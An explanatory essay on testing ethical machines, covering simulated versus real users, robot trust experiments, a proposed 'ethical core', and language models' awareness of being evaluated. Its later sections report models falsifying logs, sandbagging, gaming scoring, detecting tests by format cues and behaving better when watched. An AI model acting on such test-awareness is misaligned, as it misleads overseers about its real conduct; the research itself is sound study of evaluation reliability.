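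The calculation also assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same, as the safety engineer Lorenzo Strigini points out, quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). A company that changes the software after 200 million miles can't simply add the next 75 million to the total. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when a care robot learns on the job or its maker updates it every month.

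### What repetition cannot remove

A simulator could simulate 275 million miles of driving in much less than 12.5 years, but the result could still be meaningless because of systematic error, which more miles can't reduce.

Suppose, as an illustration, that a care robot makes a mistake with 10 per cent of real patients. A study of 50 people will rarely find exactly 10 per cent, because by chance it will include a few too many or too few of the patients the robot gets wrong. This is sampling error, and its typical size is:

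√(0.10 × 0.90 / 50) ≈ 0.042, or about 4 percentage points

Suppose a simulator makes its patients slightly harder to understand than real ones, so that the robot fails with 15 per cent of them. After a million runs, the sampling error is less than 0.04 points, so the tester will report a failure rate of 15.0 per cent. That figure looks far more exact than the result from 50 people, but it is 5 points too high, and another million runs won't correct it.

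The two errors can be put on one scale by asking how many real people would give a result with the same typical error as the simulator's:

| Simulator's error after unlimited runs | Equivalent number of real people |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 9 |
| 5 points | 36 |
| 2 points | 225 |
| 1 point | 900 |

In this example, a simulator that is off by 5 points is as informative as a study of 36 people, the median size in the review of 84 studies, and much more informative than a pilot with five. But the tester can't tell which row of the table applies without results from real people to compare with the simulator's.

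Tests with people can be biased too. Participants in the *Sidekick* study were 23 years old on average, and all rated their experience with computers at 7 out of 7. Recruiting a thousand more people like them would make the results more precise, but it wouldn't show how an 85-year-old who has never used a computer would react.

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, measured how many people a language model can stand in for when it answers surveys as if it were human. They used questions that real people had already answered and checked how many simulated answers they could use before the margin of error became misleadingly narrow. On questions of public opinion, the best of the eight models, GPT-4o, gave about as much information as 58 people. On school mathematics, every model gave about as much as 20 pupils or fewer. A researcher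 who generated 10,000 answers from any of these models would still have learned no more about the public than from a small survey. Seven of the eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

A tester can correct a simulator's bias by running some of the same cases in reality. Badithela and colleagues did this with a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

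estimate = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) in the paired cases

Suppose the arm succeeds in 80 per cent of thousands of simulated cases, but its success rate is 10 percentage points lower in reality than in simulation when both use the same objects. Its estimated real success rate is then 70 per cent. More simulated trials can make the 80 per cent figure as precise as the tester likes, but the 10-point gap is measured only from the paired cases, so uncertainty about the gap limits the precision of the final estimate.

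The researchers reached this limit with 60 real evaluations of one control program. Their most efficient method stopped improving by about 5,000 simulated evaluations, and increasing the number to 50,000 didn't help. They had only about 2,100 simulated objects and reused them to reach these totals. Adding simulation reduced the number of real trials needed by 20 to 25 per cent where the simulated and real scores were moderately or strongly correlated, but made no difference in a case where the correlation was close to zero.

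The paired cases may be the hardest part of testing an ethical machine. A tester can compare how a simulated patient and a real one respond when a robot reminds them to take a painkiller. No tester could collect the same pairs for missed insulin, so testers couldn't make the correction in the cases where a wrong estimate does the most harm.

### When simulation costs more

Badithela and colleagues' simulator also took a lot of work to build. Just to simulate an arm that moves objects across a table, they made three-dimensional models of about 120 objects from photographs, copied the robot's gripper, scanned the background, matched the position of two cameras and adjusted the lighting. They write that such simulations take substantial effort and are difficult to adapt to new tasks.

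The simulated home with the closed bathroom door was much simpler, but it left out almost everything about a real home except the layout and the rules. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) notes that conventional simulators often perform poorly on scenes that are visually complex or involve physical contact and soft materials. Much of a carer's work, such as dressing or washing someone, involves all three. *GigaWorld-1* examines world models as an alternative. These models learn from data to predict what a robot will see after each action. They could spare testers from building every room by hand, but Badithela and colleagues warn that world models sometimes invent things and still have difficulty with real physics.

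The cost of each trial can also rise for language-model agents. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 for benchmarks in science, mathematics and programming. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, but the price of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the newest models are larger and generate more text while they reason. For example, if each unit of text becomes 10 times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much text, the bill is 10 times higher.

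Repeating last year's test on last year's model may cost less each time, while testing each new model before its release may cost more. Gundlach and colleagues worry that rising prices will exclude small academic groups, which would leave more of the testing to companies that can afford it.

Tests with people can be very cheap if participants don't have to meet the machine. *Vid2Real HRI* recruited 420 people through the survey site Prolific to watch videos of a robot, and analysed answers from 385 of them. The Moral Machine relied on volunteers. At the *Sidekick* study's rate of $15 an hour, a five-minute survey would cost $1.25 per person before the site's fee, less than the average cost of an agent run in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*.

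Nallur's argument is therefore strongest for studies in which people spend hours with a physical robot and a member of staff, and much weaker for surveys. A tester with $2,000 could ask well over a thousand people whether they approve of a robot's decision, and would save little by simulating their answers.

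## Can a simulated person stand in for a real one?

Trials with simulated people are useful only if those people behave enough like the people the machine will affect. Testers can check this by giving real and simulated people the same task, and several teams have done so.

### Scripts, probabilities and language models

A scripted proxy does only what the tester planned. The H-robot that drove towards the hole and the simulated resident who told the robot to stay out of the bathroom were both scripted proxies. A real resident might leave the bathroom door open, or ban the robot and then call for it two minutes later.

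A statistical proxy behaves partly at random, like the simulated dementia patients who got lost with a set probability. It varies only in ways that someone has quantified. Suppose hints from a smart watch help 20 per cent of the time on average. If every resident has that same chance with each hint, about 67 per cent will find their way within five hints. The average is also 20 per cent if one resident in five understands every hint and the rest never understand any, but then only 20 per cent will find their way, and each extra hint delays the nurse for the others.

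A language model can play a simulated user without a script, so it can answer questions the tester didn't expect. But it has no pain to describe and nothing to lose if the advice is bad, and it may use words that a patient wouldn't. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (2026), the simulated patient spoke of a "bulging disc" pressing on a spinal nerve and held firmly to a wrong self-diagnosis. The researchers acknowledge that real patients usually mislead in subtler ways, such as leaving out a symptom. They meant the simulated patient as a stress test, which can expose a weakness even if few patients behave that way. The machine probably fails more often in such a test than it would with ordinary patients.

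### Real and simulated patients

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in Britain. Participants read stories about health problems at home and imagined the problems were their own. They chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had revised the ten stories until they agreed on the right level of care, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

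Three groups could consult a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and health websites. The researchers then repeated the experiment with simulated patients. GPT-4o played every patient and held 300 conversations with the three models. It was told to use everyday language and not to invent symptoms.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
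|---|---|---|
| the models alone, given the whole story | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| real people using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using a language model chose the right level of care about as often as the control group, and they were significantly worse at naming a relevant condition. A tester who had only the simulated patients would have expected much better results and could have accepted a flawed design.

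A tester couldn't correct the simulated results by subtracting the difference, because it varied from story to story. When simulated patients did 10 percentage points better on one story than on another, real people typically did only 2 to 3 points better at choosing the level of care. For naming conditions, the simulated and real results were unrelated. Each comparison covers only ten stories, so these figures are imprecise, but even the upper ends of their margins of error are far below the 10 points expected from a reliable proxy. A tester therefore couldn't use the simulation to identify which illnesses were most likely to cause trouble.

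The simulated patients were also too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of story and model, all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose wrongly. Real people who read the same story differed in what they told the model and in how they interpreted its answer. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the real conversations and found that in 16 of them, the person's first message lacked important information. Even when a model's reply included a relevant condition, many people left it out of their final answer. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one got advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

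The participants weren't ill, so they were acting too. Someone with a sudden, terrible headache might describe it more carefully than a volunteer would, or much less clearly. The three models also date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical benchmarks but don't know whether people using them will also do better.

### Training a simulated user

Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, made a similar comparison with 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral scenarios from MMLU, a widely used benchmark. They measured how often GPT-4o and a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, answered correctly on their own, and how often people answered correctly when they could talk to one of the models. Their main study had 650 participants.

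GPT-4o scored 25 percentage points higher than Llama when the models answered alone. The gap shrank to 9 points when people used them, or to 5 if those people had first tried each question without help. People asked GPT-4o vague or incomplete questions, which reduced its advantage, and they caught some of Llama's mistakes. Only 34 per cent of conversations went as a benchmark assumes, with the user passing on the question almost word for word, getting an answer and submitting it. A care home choosing between two advice programs by their benchmark scores might pay a lot more for a small improvement.

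GPT-4o's results were more encouraging on the moral questions, where its accuracy alone did not differ significantly from that of people who used it, though Llama's did. Only about a fifth of the participants received moral questions, so the study could have missed a modest difference. These questions also have official answers, and matching those answers is easier than deciding whether to report a patient who refuses his tablets.

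Despite these problems, there is a reasonable case for using simulated participants. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models realistically imitated people's answers to surveys and social science experiments. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's answers to public opinion questions were about as informative as a small survey. Moral surveys often aim to measure the average opinion on a familiar question, and simulated participants may give researchers a useful first estimate of it.

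A simulated user can also improve by learning from real ones. Chang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the simulated user, trained it on people's conversations about 237 of the questions, and tested it on the other 159. The table gives the correlation between each method's score on a question and the score of real people using the model, with 1 being a perfect match.

| How the tester predicts people's results | People using GPT-4o | People using Llama |
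|---|---|---|
| ask the model directly, with no user | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| add an untrained simulated user | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| add a simulated user trained on real conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Predictions were worse with the untrained simulated user than with no user at all. Its main fault was not making the mistakes people make, so it had perfect accuracy on far more questions than people did. Training reduced this problem and cut the typical error per question from 19 to 15 points for GPT-4o and from 23 to 17 for Llama.

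A correlation of 0.63 accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation between questions (0.63²). Some of the rest is chance, because the researchers had as few as five human answers to a question. The test questions also came from the same subjects as the training questions. To simulate patients who refuse medicine, a tester would need conversations with such patients, and nobody has shown that training on mathematics and physics would help. The tester would therefore have to run a human study before training could extend its results.

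### Simulated shoppers

Simulated users may represent some people better than others. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lost in Simulation* with τ-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles returns and order changes for an online shop. A language model normally plays the customer. The agent succeeds if the shop's database ends up exactly as it should and the customer has received all the information they requested.

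The researchers ran the tasks five times with a simulated customer and picked 18 of them, three at each of six success rates from 0 to 100 per cent. They then asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in four tasks each. Most groups had about 40 people. GPT-4o was the agent throughout. To measure how well the simulation matched each group, the researchers compared success rates at every level of difficulty and averaged the differences, ignoring whether the simulation was too high or too low:

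average gap = Σ *w* × |success with people − success with simulated customers|

Here *w* is the share of the human conversations at each level.

| Real customers | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulation |
|---|---|---|
| White Americans who speak Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| Indians aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
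| Kenyans aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigerians aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The difference between the two American groups was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. It was largest among people aged 55 or over, at 52.1 against 33.4 per cent, although only 22 of them spoke African American Vernacular English. The differences between countries were not significant.

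An ethical test should reveal faults such as an agent serving older Black customers worse than other customers. A test with one simulated customer can't do this because it produces only a single success rate. The tester could tell the model simulating the customer to play a member of a particular group, but Seshadri and colleagues report that earlier attempts had mixed results and sometimes relied on harmful stereotypes.

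The simulated customers were also unusually polite. They used phrases such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2 per cent of their messages, compared with 19.9 per cent for people, and asked questions about twice as often. When Seshadri and colleagues told them to be less polite, they matched real people more closely for some of the groups that the simulation had represented worst.

Conversations with real people also went wrong for different reasons. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real people, and judged who had caused each failure. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9 per cent of the simulated conversations but 24.5 per cent of the human ones. In most of the other human conversations, the customer had misunderstood the task or done only part of it. A developer who saw only the simulated failures would work on the agent's accuracy and miss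 that many customers needed an agent that noticed their confusion.

A newer language model isn't necessarily a better stand-in. Across all 115 shop tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0 per cent of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 per cent when the later Sonnet 4.5 did. Seshadri and colleagues could not tell whether the score rose because Sonnet 4.5 was more capable or because it had seen the tasks during its training.

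### What an average conceals

The simulated customers' success rate on the 18 tasks averaged 50 per cent, because the researchers chose equal numbers of tasks at 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent. The rate for real speakers of Standard American English was 50.6 per cent. The simulation was off by 11.7 points at a typical level of difficulty, but the two averages were almost the same because overestimates at some levels cancelled out underestimates at others.

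Across all the American participants, the agent succeeded in 30.8 per cent of the tasks that it had never completed with a simulated customer. On tasks that it had completed 60 per cent of the time in simulation, it succeeded with only 39.0 per cent of people. Relying on the simulation could therefore lead testers to reject an agent that handles hard requests adequately, or to approve one that handles moderate requests badly.

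Some of the error on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers sorted them. An agent that completes a task 20 per cent of the time has a 33 per cent chance of failing it in all five runs (0.8⁵), so a few such tasks could have ended up in the 0 per cent group. New runs with simulated customers might also have produced some successes. But sorting can't explain the difference between the dialect groups, because the researchers compared both groups with the same simulated results.

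An average can also hide large errors about a small group. If a simulator is exactly right about 95 per cent of residents and off by 40 points for the other 5 per cent, the average error is 2 points. Most testers would accept that, but the 5 per cent might be the residents with advanced dementia.

An average can also hide unusual reactions. Suppose 100 residents rate a care robot that checks on them at night. Ninety give it 4 out of 5, and ten, who woke up terrified, give it 1. The average is 3.7. A simulation in which 70 residents give it 4 and 30 give it 3 has the same average, but nobody in it is terrified. Bean and colleagues' simulated patients nearly always agreed with one another, which suggests that language models may produce this sort of uniformity. A tester should therefore compare the whole spread of answers, including the worst, as well as the average.

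None of these comparisons followed people for long. The shop tasks took each participant 35 to 40 minutes, and the simulated customers started each conversation from scratch. A resident who welcomes a robot's reminders in the first week may ignore them by the tenth, or stop keeping track of her own tablets because the robot does it. A simulated resident who behaved exactly like her on the first day might not change in the same ways.

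### Following a robot through smoke

A tester can also keep real participants and simulate only the building and the robot. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) did this with 235 people online in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*. In each of two rounds, participants had to find the exit from a virtual office and could choose a robot as a guide. Some robots went straight to the exit. Others took about three times as long, or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight. After bad guidance, people's reported trust in the robot fell by 53 per cent, and most of those who lost trust chose not to use it again.

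The stakes in the story also affected what people did. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) describes two versions of the task. One offered a bonus of up to $1 for a quick exit, and the other told participants that they would survive only if they got out in time. After a failure, decisions to follow the robot fell by 30 per cent in the bonus version and by 50 per cent in the survival version. Some people in the bonus version distrusted the robot but used it anyway, because they thought a bad guide was better than none.

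In a more realistic virtual test, the robot got lost while leading people to a meeting, and then an emergency began. Again, people became much less willing to follow it. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes how the team recreated this test in a physical building, expecting the same result.

Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports an experiment with 42 volunteers, most of them students. A robot controlled by a hidden researcher led each person to a conference room. For some, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down. While the volunteers read an article behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off the alarm. When the volunteers came out, the robot pointed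 them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked exit they had come in through.

Of the 29 people whose robot had made a mistake, 27 followed it or stayed beside it, as did all 13 people whose robot had not. R&D World (2016) quotes Robinette giving a slightly different count: 37 of the 42 followed the robot, two waited with it and three left by the marked exit. With only 29 people, the true share who would follow or stay with an unreliable robot could be as low as about 77 per cent. Even that would be very different from the virtual tests, where many people stopped using the robot after it made a mistake.

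A designer who relied on the virtual tests might expect people to abandon a faulty robot, and so build in fewer safeguards. In the physical building, people's caution gave them almost no protection. The evacuation results also suggest that many people would follow the bad advice of the robot with the reversed minus sign, which matches the assumption in its engine.

The comparison doesn't show that the physical setting alone made the difference. The samples differed, and the virtual participants had to decide in advance whether they wanted a guide, while the volunteers walked out of a room and found the robot already pointing. Wagner and colleagues add that some volunteers dismissed the danger as part of the experiment, and many never noticed the exit sign. If people didn't realise they had a choice, following the robot may not have been a sign of trust, even though 81 per cent said afterwards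 that it meant they trusted the robot.

Ethical rules prevented the researchers from putting anyone in real danger, so the physical test was also partly a simulation. Researchers may still be able to learn about some kinds of emergency behaviour from virtual tests. *When Should a Robot Apologize?* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2018) cites a study by Atkinson and Clark that found people's behaviour in dangerous situations carries over to virtual environments.

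Experiments that vary only the robot's presence give clearer evidence that presence matters. Wagner and colleagues describe one by Bainbridge and others, in which a robot asked people to throw books in the rubbish. People were more likely to comply when the robot was in the room than when it gave the same instruction by video. Li (2015) surveyed such experiments in *The benefit of being physically present* and found that robots were more persuasive and made a better impression in person than on a screen. People responded no differently to a physical robot and a virtual character when both appeared on a screen. A tester who shows people a video of a care robot may therefore underestimate how readily they would do what it says in person.

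People may also obey a robot they suspect is dangerous. Wagner and colleagues describe a 2017 study in which Booth and others sent a robot to the locked doors of a student dormitory, where it asked passers-by to let it in. The people it approached didn't know they were in an experiment, so they couldn't dismiss the risk as part of one. Fifteen of them said the robot might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of the 15 let it in.

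## Does a system behave in a test as it does in use?

Even with perfectly realistic participants, a test can mislead if the machine behaves differently during the test. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected an emissions test from the way the driver used the accelerator, then adjusted the engine to pollute less. Volkswagen said 11 million cars had this software. Arnold and Scheutz use the case in *The “big red button” is too late* (2018) to argue that inspectors have to examine how a system works as well as what it produces.

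Volkswagen's engineers planned their deception, but a machine that learns could come to behave differently in use than in tests without anyone planning it. Arnold and Scheutz imagine a driverless car that adapts to improve its performance. Because it slows down whenever it classifies someone as a pedestrian waiting to cross, it could gradually unlearn that category and speed through junctions. A test done before the change would not show how the car now behaves on the road.

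Arnold and Scheutz conclude that testing has to continue for as long as the machine learns, and that the machine must be unable to detect the test or change the principles behind it. They still prefer machines whose reasoning outsiders can verify in advance. They intend this proposal for all other machines, where a tester can observe the inputs and outputs but not the reasoning that connects them.

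### The ethical core

They call the proposal an ethical core. It is a layer of software between the hardware and the machine's own program. The program runs inside a virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software, so it has no access to the layer beneath. The core has four parts:

- a simulated environment that the machine's sensors can't distinguish from the real one;
- a generator that writes morally difficult scenarios, each with a correct response;
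- connections that can feed the program simulated sensor signals and intercept its commands to the motors;
- a minimal shutdown system that can bring the machine to a safe stop.

Suppose a care robot is serving tea in the dining room. At a random moment, the core adjusts its simulation until it produces the same sensor readings as the real room. It then copies the robot's program, memory included, and starts the copy in the simulation, where a resident begins to choke, while the original goes on serving tea. If the copy calls for help, the core deletes it. If the copy rolls past, the core stops both programs and parks the robot.

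Testing a copy means nobody in the real dining room goes without help during the test. It also prevents the original robot from learning about tests, because the copy's experiences never reach it.

Arnold and Scheutz admit several weaknesses. A pass doesn't guarantee that the machine is ethical. Matching the simulation to the room may take time, and may be possible only at certain moments. The scenarios also have to be as morally difficult as the situations the machine will face. The core can't yet assess harm that develops slowly, or determine how far a machine is responsible for harm it allows another machine to cause.

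Their defence against cheating is less convincing. They argue that a program can easily generate a scenario together with its answer, while the machine has to work the answer out from what it perceives. This makes the right answer hard to fake, but the machine could still notice that it is being tested. Volkswagen's software recognised tests without any understanding of pollution. A copied care robot doesn't remember earlier tests, but it does remember ordinary days, and an afternoon with a choking resident and a kitchen fire would be unlike any of them.

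The core would also need very reliable scoring, because a failed test shuts the robot down. If a sound robot failed one scenario in a hundred because the simulation misrepresented something, hourly tests would wrongly shut it down about once every four days. Each scenario also needs a clearly correct response, so the core could use the case of the choking resident but not that of the refused painkiller.

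### Invented workplaces

Developers test language-model agents in a similar way, though usually before release and in made-up situations. In MACHIAVELLI, the agent picks its actions from a list. In many newer tests, it receives instructions, files and tools as an employee would, and writes its own messages and commands. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) describes several of these environments, which OpenAI used in joint work with the evaluation company Apollo Research.

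| Test | The agent's situation | What counts as misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Log Falsification | its readings exceed a required limit, and honest logs will bring penalties | writing false readings |
| Impossible Coding Task | it has to fix a software fault that nobody could fix as described | claiming to have fixed it |
| Sandbagging QA | it learns that a high score will lead to the removal of some of its abilities | getting answers wrong on purpose |
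| Powerseeking Survey | it answers a survey privately, then has to give a safety board a copy | changing the answers |

These tests are called alignment evaluations, where alignment means how closely a model behaves as its makers intend. The tester knows the true reading or the original answers, so they can score the agent's honesty without a theory of ethics. What counts as correct is much less open to dispute than in a trolley problem.

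Other models now do much of the assessment. A forum critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, points out that the evaluators Anthropic used came largely from the same model family. If these models all share an assumption, their agreement is weak evidence.

### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a system's recognition that it is being tested. OpenAI looked for it in the reasoning that its model o3 wrote before answering. One stage of training was meant to improve the model's abilities and came before any safety training. During that stage, the share of alignment tests that o3 identified as such in its reasoning rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. None of the training tasks were alignment tests. The share of ability tests that o3 described as alignment tests stayed at zero, so it hadn't simply begun to describe every test that way.

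Written reasoning reveals only what a model puts into words. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, instead asked 12 models directly. Each model read 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and answered up to five questions about each, such as whether it came from a benchmark. A transcript's score is the share of answers that indicate a test:

score = answers indicating a test / questions asked

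The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The models' results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family did best. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research also found the ability to detect tests in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

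The exact figures depend on the transcripts used. Every model judged transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be more like real use, and which model wrote a transcript accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in scores. Being asked may also make a model suspicious, so Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted.

There is a large gap between how often a model recognises a test when asked and how often it does so unprompted. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured both for GPT-5.2. They also counted "metagaming", which is reasoning about graders, rewards or oversight that are not part of the task's scenario.

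| Source of GPT-5.2's transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning contains metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| tests for scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| tests for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |

The model identified the tests mostly by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or wanting help with schoolwork.

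A model may also register that it is in a test without writing anything about it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the internal activity of six openly available models. All six had a pattern that separated test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's outputs contained no sign of awareness, and the strength of the internal pattern hardly predicted which outputs would contain one. A tester who reads only the written reasoning can therefore miss much of a model's awareness of being tested.

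Measures can even give opposite results. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that this model mentioned being tested more often than its recent predecessors, while data from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, suggested the reverse. Anthropic concluded that the Petri result was wrong.

### What recognition does to conduct

Recognising a test does no harm if the model behaves the same anyway. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 per cent of tempting situations but never when it suspects a test. If *a* is the share of runs in which it does suspect one, the tester will observe:

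observed misconduct = (1 − *a*) × 20%

If the model's reasoning in scheming tests reveals all its suspicions, it suspects a test in about 27 per cent of runs (*a* is about 0.27), and the tester sees misconduct in 14.6 per cent. That is lower than the rate in real use, which would be at least 19 per cent with *a* at 0.05 or less, but it is still a clear warning. If the model suspects a test in every case it could identify when asked, *a* is almost 1 and the tester sees almost no misconduct.

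The calculation assumes that suspecting a test always improves behaviour, but the evidence is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) collects the findings. In one study, editing a model's reasoning to add or remove remarks about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. Across models, such remarks often accompany safer behaviour. But in an experiment on openly available reasoning models, inserting or deleting the remarks had small effects at most.

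A system's awareness of being tested can also make it behave worse. Abdelnabi and Salem, in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), describe models that carried out harmful requests because they reasoned that the situation was hypothetical. In one example, a model that had refused a request complied after the researchers altered its internal activity to increase its awareness of being tested. A care robot could similarly ignore a collapsed resident because it had classified the resident as an actor.

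The simplest experiment is to tell the model that it is in a test and see what changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a forum post by peralice from November 2026, describes doing this in a task where cheating was easy. Peralice added one line telling the model that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
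|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The post calls its results very tentative, and these particular results come from a single task. But they suggest that two versions of one model can respond quite differently, so a finding that awareness hardly matters may not hold for the next release. Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10 per cent of runs across the whole benchmark, compared with about 30 per cent for the next most honest model, but it exploited flaws in the scoring of an ordinary programming task. A tester who used only the benchmark would probably have overrated its honesty.

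Models may also behave better for some values than for others. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, reports an experiment by Manodeep Ray, Vivek Srivastava and colleagues, who gave ten models everyday dilemmas in which following a rule meant setting aside one of 32 values, such as sympathy or autonomy. Models followed the rule more often when told that someone might monitor their answers than when told that nobody would. Averaged over the values, the difference was about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model.

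About a quarter of the variation came from particular combinations of model and value. The researchers worded the rules differently for each value, so some of this may reflect the wording. Still, if a tester found that a care robot respected privacy whether or not anyone was watching, they couldn't assume the same about its honesty.

### Counting awareness without measuring its effect

Anthropic now reports how often awareness of being tested influences its models' behaviour in automated audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator inspects the model's internal activity in each transcript, and a judge rates from 1 to 10 how far the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape what it did. A rating of 6 or more requires a link to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in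 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether these choices became better or worse, or by how much. This matters for how we read earlier assurances. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported "no new concerning alignment properties", and by the later count, awareness had shaped a choice in nearly a third of that model's audits. The assurance may well be correct, but without the direction of the effect, outsiders can't tell how much the audits support it.

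Some evaluators have become more cautious. Heidari and colleagues mention one outside organisation that declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model frequently remarked that it was being tested, which made the results unreliable. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, an overview on the forum LessWrong, the research organisation METR named this problem as its main concern when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6. METR rated its agreement as "Uncertain" on the claim that the model could not hide misaligned goals.

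Training can make the uncertainty worse. At the end of the training stage that OpenAI studied, the model falsified its logs in 95.2 per cent of runs of that test, and metagaming appeared in 54.9 per cent. In the released version, the figures were 0.7 and 2.7 per cent. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the model learned to be honest for the right reasons or stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. In the sandbagging test, by contrast, misconduct rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent and metagaming from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent.

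Researchers have two kinds of remedy when a model behaves differently in tests. The first is to change the model's internal activity during the test, which requires access to its internals. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently in tests, then used this method to make it behave in a test as it did with real users. The second is to make the test more convincing. In *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, models became suspicious because of an implausible task rather than unrealistic scenery. For a care robot, that would mean spending less effort on making the room look real and more on choosing requests that people would plausibly make.

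### The same behaviour in tests and in use

To check directly whether a test matches real use, researchers need records of both. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI made this comparison in November 2026. They measured whether six models respected warnings in a safety test and in comparable situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

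All six models behaved worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned an evaluation in their reasoning in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones. Their beliefs about what the test was measuring seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed they were being tested. When a model correctly guessed that it should respect warnings, it did so 61.3 per cent of the time. The figure was only 22.8 per cent when it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, in which case ignoring the warning would look like the right answer.

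The danger here was a false rejection, because a developer who trusted the test would have thought the models more reckless than they were and might have trained them to obey every warning, including malicious ones. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test and real situations only approximately and that they studied only six models.

Developers can also build tests from real use. Williams and colleagues take a conversation between a person and the current model, cut it off after one of the person's messages, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. As with the ethical core's copied dining room, the test situation comes from the machine's actual work. Another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misconduct, such as deceiving the user about a tool. After release, the same checks on real conversations show whether the test predicted the new model's behaviour correctly.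 The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

GPT-5.2 classified 5.12 per cent of these replays as tests, almost the same as the 5.38 per cent for real use. Where a kind of misconduct became at least 1.5 times as common or as rare from one release to the next, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts. However, its forecast of the actual rates of misconduct by GPT-5.4 was no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model.

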